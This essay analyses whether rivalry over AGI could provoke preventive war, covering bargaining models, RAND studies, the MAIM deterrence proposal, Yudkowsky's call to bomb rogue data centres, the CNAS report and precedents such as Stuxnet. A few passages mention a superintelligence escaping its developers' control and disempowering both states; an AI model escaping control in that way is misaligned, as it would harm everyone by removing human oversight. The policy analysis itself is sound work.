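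Without an agreement, what a state can learn about its rival's progress depends largely on how weak the rival's security is. Barnett and Scher observe that states can deter one another from racing only if their projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch. Delaney says that supporters of such deterrence might even advise against giving AI projects the strongest protection. Any leading developer would find this advice hard to accept, because spies who can watch a model's progress may also be able to steal the model.

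## When would a state have reason to attack first?

A war over AGI would destroy things that both sides value, so in principle the two governments could always do better by agreeing on terms. If a state expected to get 60 per cent of what was in dispute by fighting, its rival could offer it that share without a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions and found essentially two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it.

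One reason states may fail to reach a settlement is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. A state with a secret AI system could face the same difficulty, because demonstrating what the system could do to an enemy's networks would also show the enemy what to repair.

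The other reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer such a promise to a war, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even if the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and considers the commitment problem more dangerous.

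### A small model

Suppose that two states are in dispute over a stake worth 1 in total. They will receive 0.1 of it before the rival's AI programme matures and 0.9 afterwards. The threatened state would win a war with probability 0.6 today, but only 0.1 once the rival has AGI. The winner takes everything, and fighting reduces the threatened state's payoff by 0.2.

The threatened state attacks because war now is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to it, while peace is worth at most 0.1. Before the rival has AGI, the most it can hand over is 0.1. Once it has AGI, fighting for the remaining 0.9 would be worth 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.11 to the threatened state. That state would do better to accept nothing, so the rival could keep the whole 0.9.

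Both states would have preferred a deal to war. If the war also reduced the rival's payoff by 0.2, the rival would expect only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from fighting, whereas an even split would give each state 0.5. But the rival could hand over only 0.1 of the other state's half immediately. It would have to promise the remaining 0.4 for later, when nobody could force it to keep that promise.

The threat of nuclear retaliation could prevent the attack by raising the cost of war to the threatened state, which no longer has reason to attack once that cost reaches 0.5. At a cost of 0.55, for example, attacking would be worth 0.05, and the rival could keep the peace by conceding slightly more than that. If nuclear retaliation would add a loss as large as the whole stake, a 30 per cent chance of it would raise the cost from 0.2 to 0.5.

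The speed of the change matters too. If the rival needed much longer to reach AGI, so that the states enjoyed 0.5 of the stake first, the rival could hand over up to 0.5 during that time. Peace could then be worth more to the other state than the 0.4 from war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. In his model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake, and the rival's chance of winning will rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when

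Δ × (1 − d) > d.

In the example Δ is 0.5. If d is 0.2, the left side is 0.4 and the states fight. If d is 0.55, the left side is 0.225 and they do not. Powell's model agrees with the small one in both cases, but in his the states no longer fight once war would destroy a third of the stake. Peace is easier to keep in his model because the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. With d at 0.2, it would still have 0.28 of the stake after the rival matured, instead of nothing.

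Powell also considers disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Letting a rival finish one more training run would likewise concede a source of power, since the rival would be stronger in the next negotiation. Fearon found that states can keep making such concessions without a war as long as each changes the balance only slightly. In Powell's version, a concession is sure to cause a war only if it raises the rival's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 when war would destroy a fifth of the stake. A long series of modest improvements in AI would therefore be less dangerous than one training run that everyone expected to be decisive.

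### Acting on uncertain evidence

A government would rarely know for certain that its rival was near maturity. Suppose that if the rival is not near maturity, peace is worth 0.6 to the threatened state, because the present balance of power lasts and it keeps a share that reflects its strength. Let q be the probability that the rival is near maturity. Peace is then worth

0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.5q.

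War is still worth 0.4, so attacking is better than waiting only if q is more than 0.4. With the single warning sign in the earlier example, the probability was 31 per cent. Peace is then worth about 0.45, and the government should wait. Two independent signs raise the probability to 64 per cent and lower the value of peace to 0.28, so the government would do better to attack. But more than one in three attacks launched at that probability would be against a rival that was not near maturity.

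| Cost of war | Value of war | Attack pays if q is above | One sign (31%) | Two signs (64%) | Three signs (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | Wait | Attack | Attack |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% | Wait | Attack | Attack |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% | Wait | Wait | Attack |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | Never | Wait | Wait | Wait |

With these numbers, the threshold is always twice the cost of war. The first row may explain why covert sabotage is more tempting than bombing. If sabotage has a low cost and works as well as war, a single ambiguous sign is enough to justify it.

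Political scientists have studied the same problem in nuclear weapons programmes. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), discussed in Political Violence at a Glance, argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons, not from economic growth. If a state's enemy can see that decision, the threat of attack should deter the state from making it, and there is no war. If the state can hide the decision, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone reacts. Its enemy knows this and may act on inconclusive evidence, attacking a state that was not building anything.

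In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe examine a programme that takes years. One state works towards a nuclear weapon while another gets imperfect reports of its progress. The second state can wait while the weapon seems distant, and is most tempted to attack when it believes the programme is nearly finished.

Both arguments apply less well to AI. Companies have good commercial reasons to buy chips, so even a fully visible investment does not reveal a decision to seek military dominance, and a threat against all such investment would be hard to believe. Waiting until the last moment is also riskier, because outsiders may not notice it.

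Better intelligence would not necessarily make war less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, which made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As British leaders learned more, they became more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. In the model, proof that the rival was near maturity would raise q from 31 to 100 per cent and change the best decision from waiting to attacking. An inspection might therefore start a war if it confirmed an alarm, or prevent one if it showed that the alarm was false.

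### Delay, shared losses and other complications

In this model, war settles the dispute permanently because the winner takes everything. But an attack on data centres would leave the rival's government, its researchers and probably its nuclear weapons in place. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a similar criticism of the theory of the commitment problem, which they say does not explain how fighting can solve the problem without destroying one of the states.

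Suppose a strike only delays the rival, but for long enough that the threatened state gets another 0.1 of the stake. The strike is then worth at most 0.2 before subtracting the state's losses from it, while peace is worth up to 0.1. If the rival is willing to concede that full 0.1, striking is better than peace only if those losses are below 0.1. The threatened state might gain more from a strike if it used the delay to finish its own AGI or protect its nuclear forces, and less if the strike convinced the rival to hide its next programme and work faster.

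The model also assumes that the rival benefits from its own success. But a superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both states, as Delaney points out. This risk could strengthen the threatened state's case for attacking, since it might think that losing its future to a machine was even worse than losing it to a rival. But the risk weakens the rival's case for finishing. Suppose the rival would get the remaining 0.9 if it finished and kept control, half of that if it joined a halt, and nothing if it lost control. It should then prefer the halt if it thinks the chance of losing control is more than 50 per cent. The halt would not depend on a promise about how the rival would use AGI, because the rival would not have it. The other state would still need to check that the rival had stopped.

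Another omission is the cost of staying safe without a war. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. This could matter to a state that had to keep replacing its weapons and computer systems to protect itself from a rival's steadily improving AI.

### Sabotage, repeated play and pre-emption

In the model, only one state can choose to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, instead treats the race as a game in which the United States and China can each cooperate with or sabotage the other. If they choose only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

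Some invented payoffs show how this works.

| | The rival cooperates | The rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The state cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The state sabotages | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage gives the state one more point whatever the rival does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both choose sabotage and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had.

Repetition often makes cooperation possible in a game like this. A state that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if the other state responds by sabotaging it from then on. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. In Root's analysis, however, repetition strengthens the incentives to compete.

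Repetition may not help in a race to AGI, for a reason illustrated by Fearon's example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can rely on the threat of later punishment, because the victim would be dead. If AGI were decisive, a state that trusted its rival might also lose the ability to retaliate. If the rival had a 70 per cent chance of finishing and ending the game before the next round, the chance of another round would be only 30 per cent, which is too low to sustain cooperation with the payoffs above.

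Root finds that the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest more unstable still. Fearon gives a condition for when this leaves no stable peace. Let F be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first, and S its chance if it strikes second. Neither side can rely on any peaceful division of the stake if

F − S > the two sides' costs of war added together.

If war would cost each side 0.2, peace is unstable when a state would win 75 per cent of wars by striking first but only 30 per cent by striking second. Powell compares this to a sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. AGI could increase the advantage of striking first if it made cyberattacks much more damaging to an opponent who was not expecting them.

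But Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike often causes war on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, they did not worry about it until late in the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer bargains that both sides would accept. Taiwan is the obvious candidate for such a dispute, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

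Root's final version adds dangers that accumulate for both states, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. These could make it worthwhile to cooperate in limiting the technology's spread, which brings this version closer to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Nobody can measure the payoffs, so neither game can be used to predict what the two governments would do. The games are more useful for showing that an agreement would have to make unilateral sabotage less rewarding, or convince both governments that the dangers they share are large.

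### When RAND expects an attack

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

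The danger depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, according to passages from a revised version of the paper that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). The first three correspond to numbers in the small model, and the last to the assumption that the rival will take everything once it can. If the threatened state trusted the rival to leave it half of the later 0.9, peace could be worth up to 0.55, and an attack worth 0.4 would no longer be the better choice. Relations between the two governments therefore matter even if neither can make a binding promise.

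The finding about monopolies implies that the state that comes second could be in the greatest danger just before it catches up. The size of the power shift does not obviously explain this. Suppose that a state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 after its rival caught up. This is a smaller fall than from 0.6 to 0.1, the example for a state facing a rival's first AGI. War would be worth 0.9 minus the state's losses from fighting. Peace could be worth 0.55, which is the 0.1 available now plus half of the 0.9 available later. Attack would therefore be worthwhile only if those losses were below 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the state facing a rival's first AGI. But a state that already had AGI would know that AGI was possible and what it could do, and might be able to use it to reduce its losses in an attack. A government planning a late crash programme should consider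 that the programme might provoke an attack shortly before it succeeded.

In an essay for Perry World House, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack: make it less likely to succeed, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive. Burdette and Demelash favour spreading AI work over many well-protected data centres, so that no single site is essential. If this cut the attacker's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.25, war in the small model would be worth 0.05, less than peace. But spreading the work out would take years and make inspections harder. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent to cyberattacks and other sabotage because, as Mueller notes, the victim may not know who was responsible. A state could make peace more attractive by sharing its technology or being open about its work, but only before its rival decided that promises were worthless.

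### Would leaders act on this reasoning?

Presidents and party leaders do not decide on war by comparing two numbers, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would start one over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also doubt that an attack could eliminate the rival's programme. Above all, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

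A state would also find it difficult to choose when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on a Substack about the geopolitics of AGI, argues that there is no obvious threshold and that intelligence on the other side's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war. A leader who expects better evidence next month has a reason to wait, and that reason will still apply when the month is over. The harm from waiting is uncertain and in the future, while a leader who attacked would have to answer for the consequences at once.

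A leader's personal interests may differ from the country's. In another of Powell's models, a government may choose a war that harms the country because winning would improve the government's chances of staying in power. An American president whom voters blamed for letting China win the race could be in that position, and so could a Chinese leader whose colleagues regarded restraint as weakness. But a leader who expected to lose office over the war itself would have a personal reason to avoid it.

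Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AGI may matter more than what it can do. A government might attack to stop a disarming strike that was technically impossible, or do nothing about one that was possible. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful may also make a preventive attack more likely, but leaders who know nothing about the technology would have little reason to negotiate limits on it.

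Rendall and colleagues accept that leaders could change their minds. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Leaders in 1962 had photographs of the missile sites. The comparable evidence for AI might be a rapid series of discoveries or new weapons that no human research team could have produced.

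Evidence strong enough to convince sceptical leaders might come too late for an attack to succeed. An AI that had improved enough to alarm them might also have strengthened the rival's defences or copied itself to other sites. In the small model, an attack with a cost of 0.2 is no longer worthwhile once the chance of winning falls below 0.3, even if the threatened state is certain that its rival is about to finish.

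## Who has proposed attacking or threatening AI projects, and what are the objections?

The best-known proposals for using force against AI projects have different aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in Time magazine in 2023 for a worldwide ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in 2025 to deter any state from bidding for dominance. Jacob Stokes, in a CNAS report of August 2026, discusses military strikes as one of several options for the United States if China were about to reach AGI first.

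| | Yudkowsky | MAIM | CNAS report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To enforce a worldwide ban | To deter any bid for dominance | To prepare the United States for a Chinese lead |
| Who would act | Countries that had joined the ban | Any rival able to do so | The United States |
| Trigger | A data centre that broke the ban | Signs of a bid for superintelligence | Left for an exercise to work out |
| Place of bombing | Last resort against violators | High on a ladder of threats | The last and most dangerous option |

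### A ban enforced from the air

Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, responded to an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thought six months was far too short, because he expected a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. He wanted a moratorium with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armed forces. It would limit the compute anyone could use for training, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the others should be willing to destroy it, even at some risk of nuclear war.

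The proposal would not help anyone win a race. An American AGI project would break the ban as surely as a Chinese one.

Whether bombing a data centre makes sense depends mostly on how dangerous its AI would be. Suppose the attack carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill a quarter of humanity, an expected loss of 2.5 per cent of the world's population. Bombing would be the lesser evil if the data centre had a 5 per cent chance of producing an AI that killed everyone, but not if the chance was 1 per cent. The threshold would rise from 2.5 to 5 per cent if the attack had only an even chance of preventing that AI, since someone might rebuild. Yudkowsky puts the danger far above either threshold, and many of his critics put it far below.

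The ban would be easiest to enforce if the United States and China had both joined and the violator was a much weaker country. If either refused to join, enforcement could mean a war between nuclear powers. The proposal therefore offers little to a government mainly worried about the other great power, unless the two can first agree on a treaty.

### The logic of MAIM

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument starts from the danger of being second to reach superintelligence, and from the commitment problem that would make the winner's promises worthless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises that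 a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

They expect the most dangerous step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. A recursion might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The developer would also be most likely to lose control at this stage, because people would be supervising very little of the work. Either outcome would endanger a rival, and even the developer's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

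The rest of the argument is that a threatened state could disrupt a rival's project and would rather do that than wait. Frontier data centres are expensive, enormous and hot, so a developer cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories remarkably lax, and say powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the original paper's prediction that rivals will meet any aggressive bid for AI dominance "with preventive sabotage". A government that expects this should see little point in making such a bid.

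Delaney restates the argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop one another from racing, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres and their energy supplies. For this to happen, superintelligence would have to look decisive, and leaders would have to realise this in time, see their rival's progress, be able to stop it and dare to try. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent.

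### The ladder of threats

MAIM's threats form an escalation ladder, in which each step does more damage than the one before. First, a state spies on the rival's project. It may then covertly sabotage the project so that training goes badly. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks, then kinetic attacks on data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. The original paper says only that some leaders "may contemplate" kinetic attacks if milder measures fail, and suggests that such attacks will probably be unnecessary.

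Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower steps to show their growing alarm and willingness to go further. They hope the rival will stop, or at least choose a safer method, before anyone reaches the top step.

They also recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable by saying which national security interests would lead them to sabotage an AI project, discussing red lines with one another, and letting inspectors verify what their data centres are doing. They advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement, lasting some years until states could move to a deterrence regime that was easier to verify.

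MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, which analysts call deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to prevent its rival from succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

### Does MAIM already exist?

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM partly as a description of the position AI powers are already in. This has some basis because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands prepare to disrupt it even when much less is at stake. But they give no example of a government that has sabotaged a rival's AI project or publicly threatened to. They also accept that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, and expect attitudes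 to change as security officials learn more. A threat can only deter a rival that knows about it, so secret contingency plans do not amount to MAIM.

Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that powerful states have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures in time, as does David Abecassis. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They may be right about the analysts, but a president or party leader would have to give the order, and leaders have more reasons to hesitate than analysts do.

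A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the rationality of deterring ASI* welcomed the paper's candour about conventional attacks on data centres, but complained that, like *Situational Awareness*, it presented what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable. A government that accepted this description might prepare attacks it would not otherwise have considered, and its rival could then reasonably cite those preparations as evidence that the description was true.

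### Where would the red line be?

A red line is a limit that a state says it will act to defend. Several critics think MAIM lacks one clear enough to guide a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but they reply that a recursion is a usable red line. They argue that a state would clearly be justified in stopping a huge fleet of AIs that was building the next generation of AI by itself.

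They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid.

The comparison makes MAIM look easier than it is. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but perhaps only the developer would know how much of its research AI was doing. Developers are also handing research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day when it becomes fully autonomous.

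Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years. If those projections are wrong, states could agree on an earlier red line, with inspections to check compliance. An earlier line would give more warning but cover more ordinary research. A company that used AI for half of its programming to save money might cross it without seeking dominance.

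### Poor visibility and early attacks

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out that states may be unable to observe a rival's progress and that a sudden jump in ability could surprise them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon. The LessWrong post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise a decisive AI only in hindsight, so a state that waits for proof will wait too long. Its preferred solution is a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight.

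Hendrycks and Khoja agree about these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that rational states that fail to cooperate will escalate anyway, and that clear threats with intermediate steps are safer than improvised ones. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry, and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Root gives this view some theoretical support, since sabotage is each state's best choice in the one-round version of that game, but this result follows from the payoffs Root assumes.

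The reply is strong if governments would attack one another even without MAIM. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, MAIM can reduce the risk only slightly and could increase it. Suppose a president has publicly promised to sabotage any recursion, and then receives a doubtful report that one has begun in China. Ignoring the report would make the promise look empty, so waiting for better evidence would be harder than if the president had promised nothing.

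Inspections would reduce the danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja rely on them heavily. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspectors and would make an agreement enforceable. This could work over several years. But it may take about five years of preparation before inspectors can check whether data centres follow rules on what they compute. A state that adopted MAIM when its rival was already close to AGI would therefore have the threats without most of the safeguards.

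### Protected and dispersed projects

MAIM works only while projects are vulnerable. A developer could improve its security, spread its chips over many sites or put some of them underground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that very strong cyber defences would leave rivals with only kinetic threats. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power, and its rival might well expect it to do nothing.

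Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection would take a lot of time and effort that a developer could otherwise spend on competing, and that huge data centres would remain easy to find. This is a good answer for the near future, but it gets weaker as the rival approaches AGI. By then the rival would have had longer to prepare, and its own advanced models might help defend its networks. It could also rely less on huge sites if better algorithms allowed it to finish with fewer chips.

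The same defences also keep out thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate or allow transparency, as ample evidence of hostile intentions. But a company might tighten its security and refuse inspections because someone had stolen its last model.

Burdette and Demelash instead recommend spreading AI work over well-protected sites. Either policy could reduce the chance of war, but a state cannot easily follow both. Under MAIM, a state would stay vulnerable in exchange for its rival's vulnerability, which would be a poor bargain if it doubted that the rival was really vulnerable.

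### Would sabotage cost enough to deter?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr ask why a government should give in to a threat of sabotage, since it would lose its bid for superintelligence whether it gave in or carried on and was sabotaged. Abecassis similarly doubts that an attack would harm a determined rival enough.

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, completing it will cost another 1, and stopping is worth 0. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging the project successfully, carrying on is worth

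0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

The state should therefore carry on unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent, or sabotage would harm it in some way beyond the loss of the project. If every successful attack also did 2 units of other damage, carrying on would be worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so the threat would deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would leave less for research. Threats aimed at recursion in particular could push it towards less dangerous methods. If it ignored every demand and every minor act of sabotage, other governments would learn how determined it was. These are real benefits, but by then deterrence would have failed and MAIM would have become a campaign of attacks.

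Wildeford and Delaney raise the related objection that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, and that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say neither matters, since a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That answers the objection as far as denial is concerned. But sabotage is also supposed to warn the rival that worse will follow, and the warning fails if the rival mistakes the sabotage for one of the ordinary faults that often interrupt large training runs. A state that expected sabotage might also blame an ordinary fault on its rival and retaliate, which may be more dangerous.

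Rehman and his co-authors also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid would be self-defence. As an example of what rivals have reason to fear, they cite the "country of geniuses" in a data centre described by Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic. Their argument could therefore justify Chinese sabotage of Anthropic as readily as American sabotage of a laboratory in Beijing.

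### What CNAS recommended

One of the nine recommendations in CNAS's summary of Stokes's report is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. Officials would act out an imagined crisis to find out what they would need to know and decide, and they might conclude that no intervention would work. The summary does not recommend bombing China.

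Stokes thinks the United States needs to prepare even though its companies are ahead, because a surprise breakthrough could put China close to AGI first. In passages that journalists have quoted, he says a "laggard state" could try to sabotage a rival's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he reasons that states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice short of war.

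That is a weak guide to how a state would react to losing AGI. Governments have tolerated cyberattacks that stole secrets or caused limited disruption. China's leaders might take an attack much more seriously if they believed it had denied China a decisive advantage, whatever method the United States had used.

Stokes discusses kinetic attack last and, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, calls it the most dangerous choice, with the greatest risk of escalation. He has also said that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. The strikes he discusses could come before China had AGI, or afterwards against the data centres running it. A later strike would probably achieve less, since the weights might be elsewhere by then, but the United States would have better evidence that AGI existed.

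At an online event on 3 September 2026, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He wanted officials to understand the technology before working out the policy, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. He has acknowledged that for decades American agencies have not organised themselves to steal technological secrets, which makes his recommendation to prepare to steal a Chinese AGI harder to carry out.

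### How the press reported it

The South China Morning Post reported that Stokes had urged Washington to consider military strikes. Other outlets followed its account, and some went further. TechRadar wrote in its headline that Stokes had called to "bomb Chinese data centers". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented the discussion as a proposal, although it noted that no incident had occurred. Wilkins described readiness drills, which was closer to the original, but still wrote that Stokes's idea was simply to bomb the data centres.

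The coverage had some basis, since Stokes discussed strikes and asked agencies to think about when they might be justified. But preparing an option is different from recommending its use. Studying an attack carefully might make a government less likely to order one in a panic, though having plans ready might also make the attack easier to order.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and that attacking them because of how China might use them would be extremely reckless. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which reported his remarks on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, said the think tank report proposing the strikes was not US government policy, but that discussing them in public would poison the atmosphere.

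The report also does not commit CNAS as a whole, since CNAS says that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect their authors' views (CNAS, 2025). In December 2025 the CNAS website had carried a commentary on proposals ranging from an AGI Manhattan Project to military pre-emption, which recommended humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do (CNAS, 2025).

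### Chinese reactions

Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main press group, stressed that people move between CNAS and the government. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the think tank, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific. The editorial acknowledged that Stokes had warned of escalation, but argued that his ideas could still become official policy. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It favoured open international cooperation on AI.

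Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, also called for military preparations. *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, summarises his post on the social media site Weibo. He said that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and then targets in the United States itself. He suggested using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, which he thought China could easily afford at a few hundred million yuan each.

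Neither the editorial nor Hu's post is a statement by the Chinese government, and Hu has long made blunt threats. His post is still useful evidence of how a supporter of the government might expect it to respond. The post concerns military strikes, so it does not contradict Stokes's guess that a cyberattack would provoke less retaliation.

Hu also again demanded that China increase its ready nuclear warheads to more than 1,000 as soon as possible, faster than the Pentagon expects. He said he did not want a war, and that the firmer and better prepared China was, the more likely the two countries were to avoid one. This is deterrence by punishment, and it would impose the kind of additional harm that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think a threat to AI projects alone would lack.

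## What have attacks on weapons programmes achieved, and how could one on AI escalate?

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching AGI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which governments have tried to stop with commandos, aircraft and malicious software since 1942. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities up to 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the most important sites were. The successful attackers struck well before the target was close to building a bomb.

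### From Norway to Iran

| Attack | Stage of the programme | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy water, 1942–44 | Reactor research, after Germany had dropped its plans for a wartime bomb | A few months' lost production |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A research reactor not yet in use | Disputed: a slower technical route, but a much larger effort |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A reactor not yet in use | Length unknown, but Syria has not built a bomb |
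| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Uranium enrichment under way | From almost nothing to about two years |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment close to weapons grade | From a few months to about two years |

Germany's reactor research needed heavy water, which came from one plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, and it lost a few months' production, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. When Germany tried to ship heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The operations slowed the research, but Germany was not on course to build a bomb.

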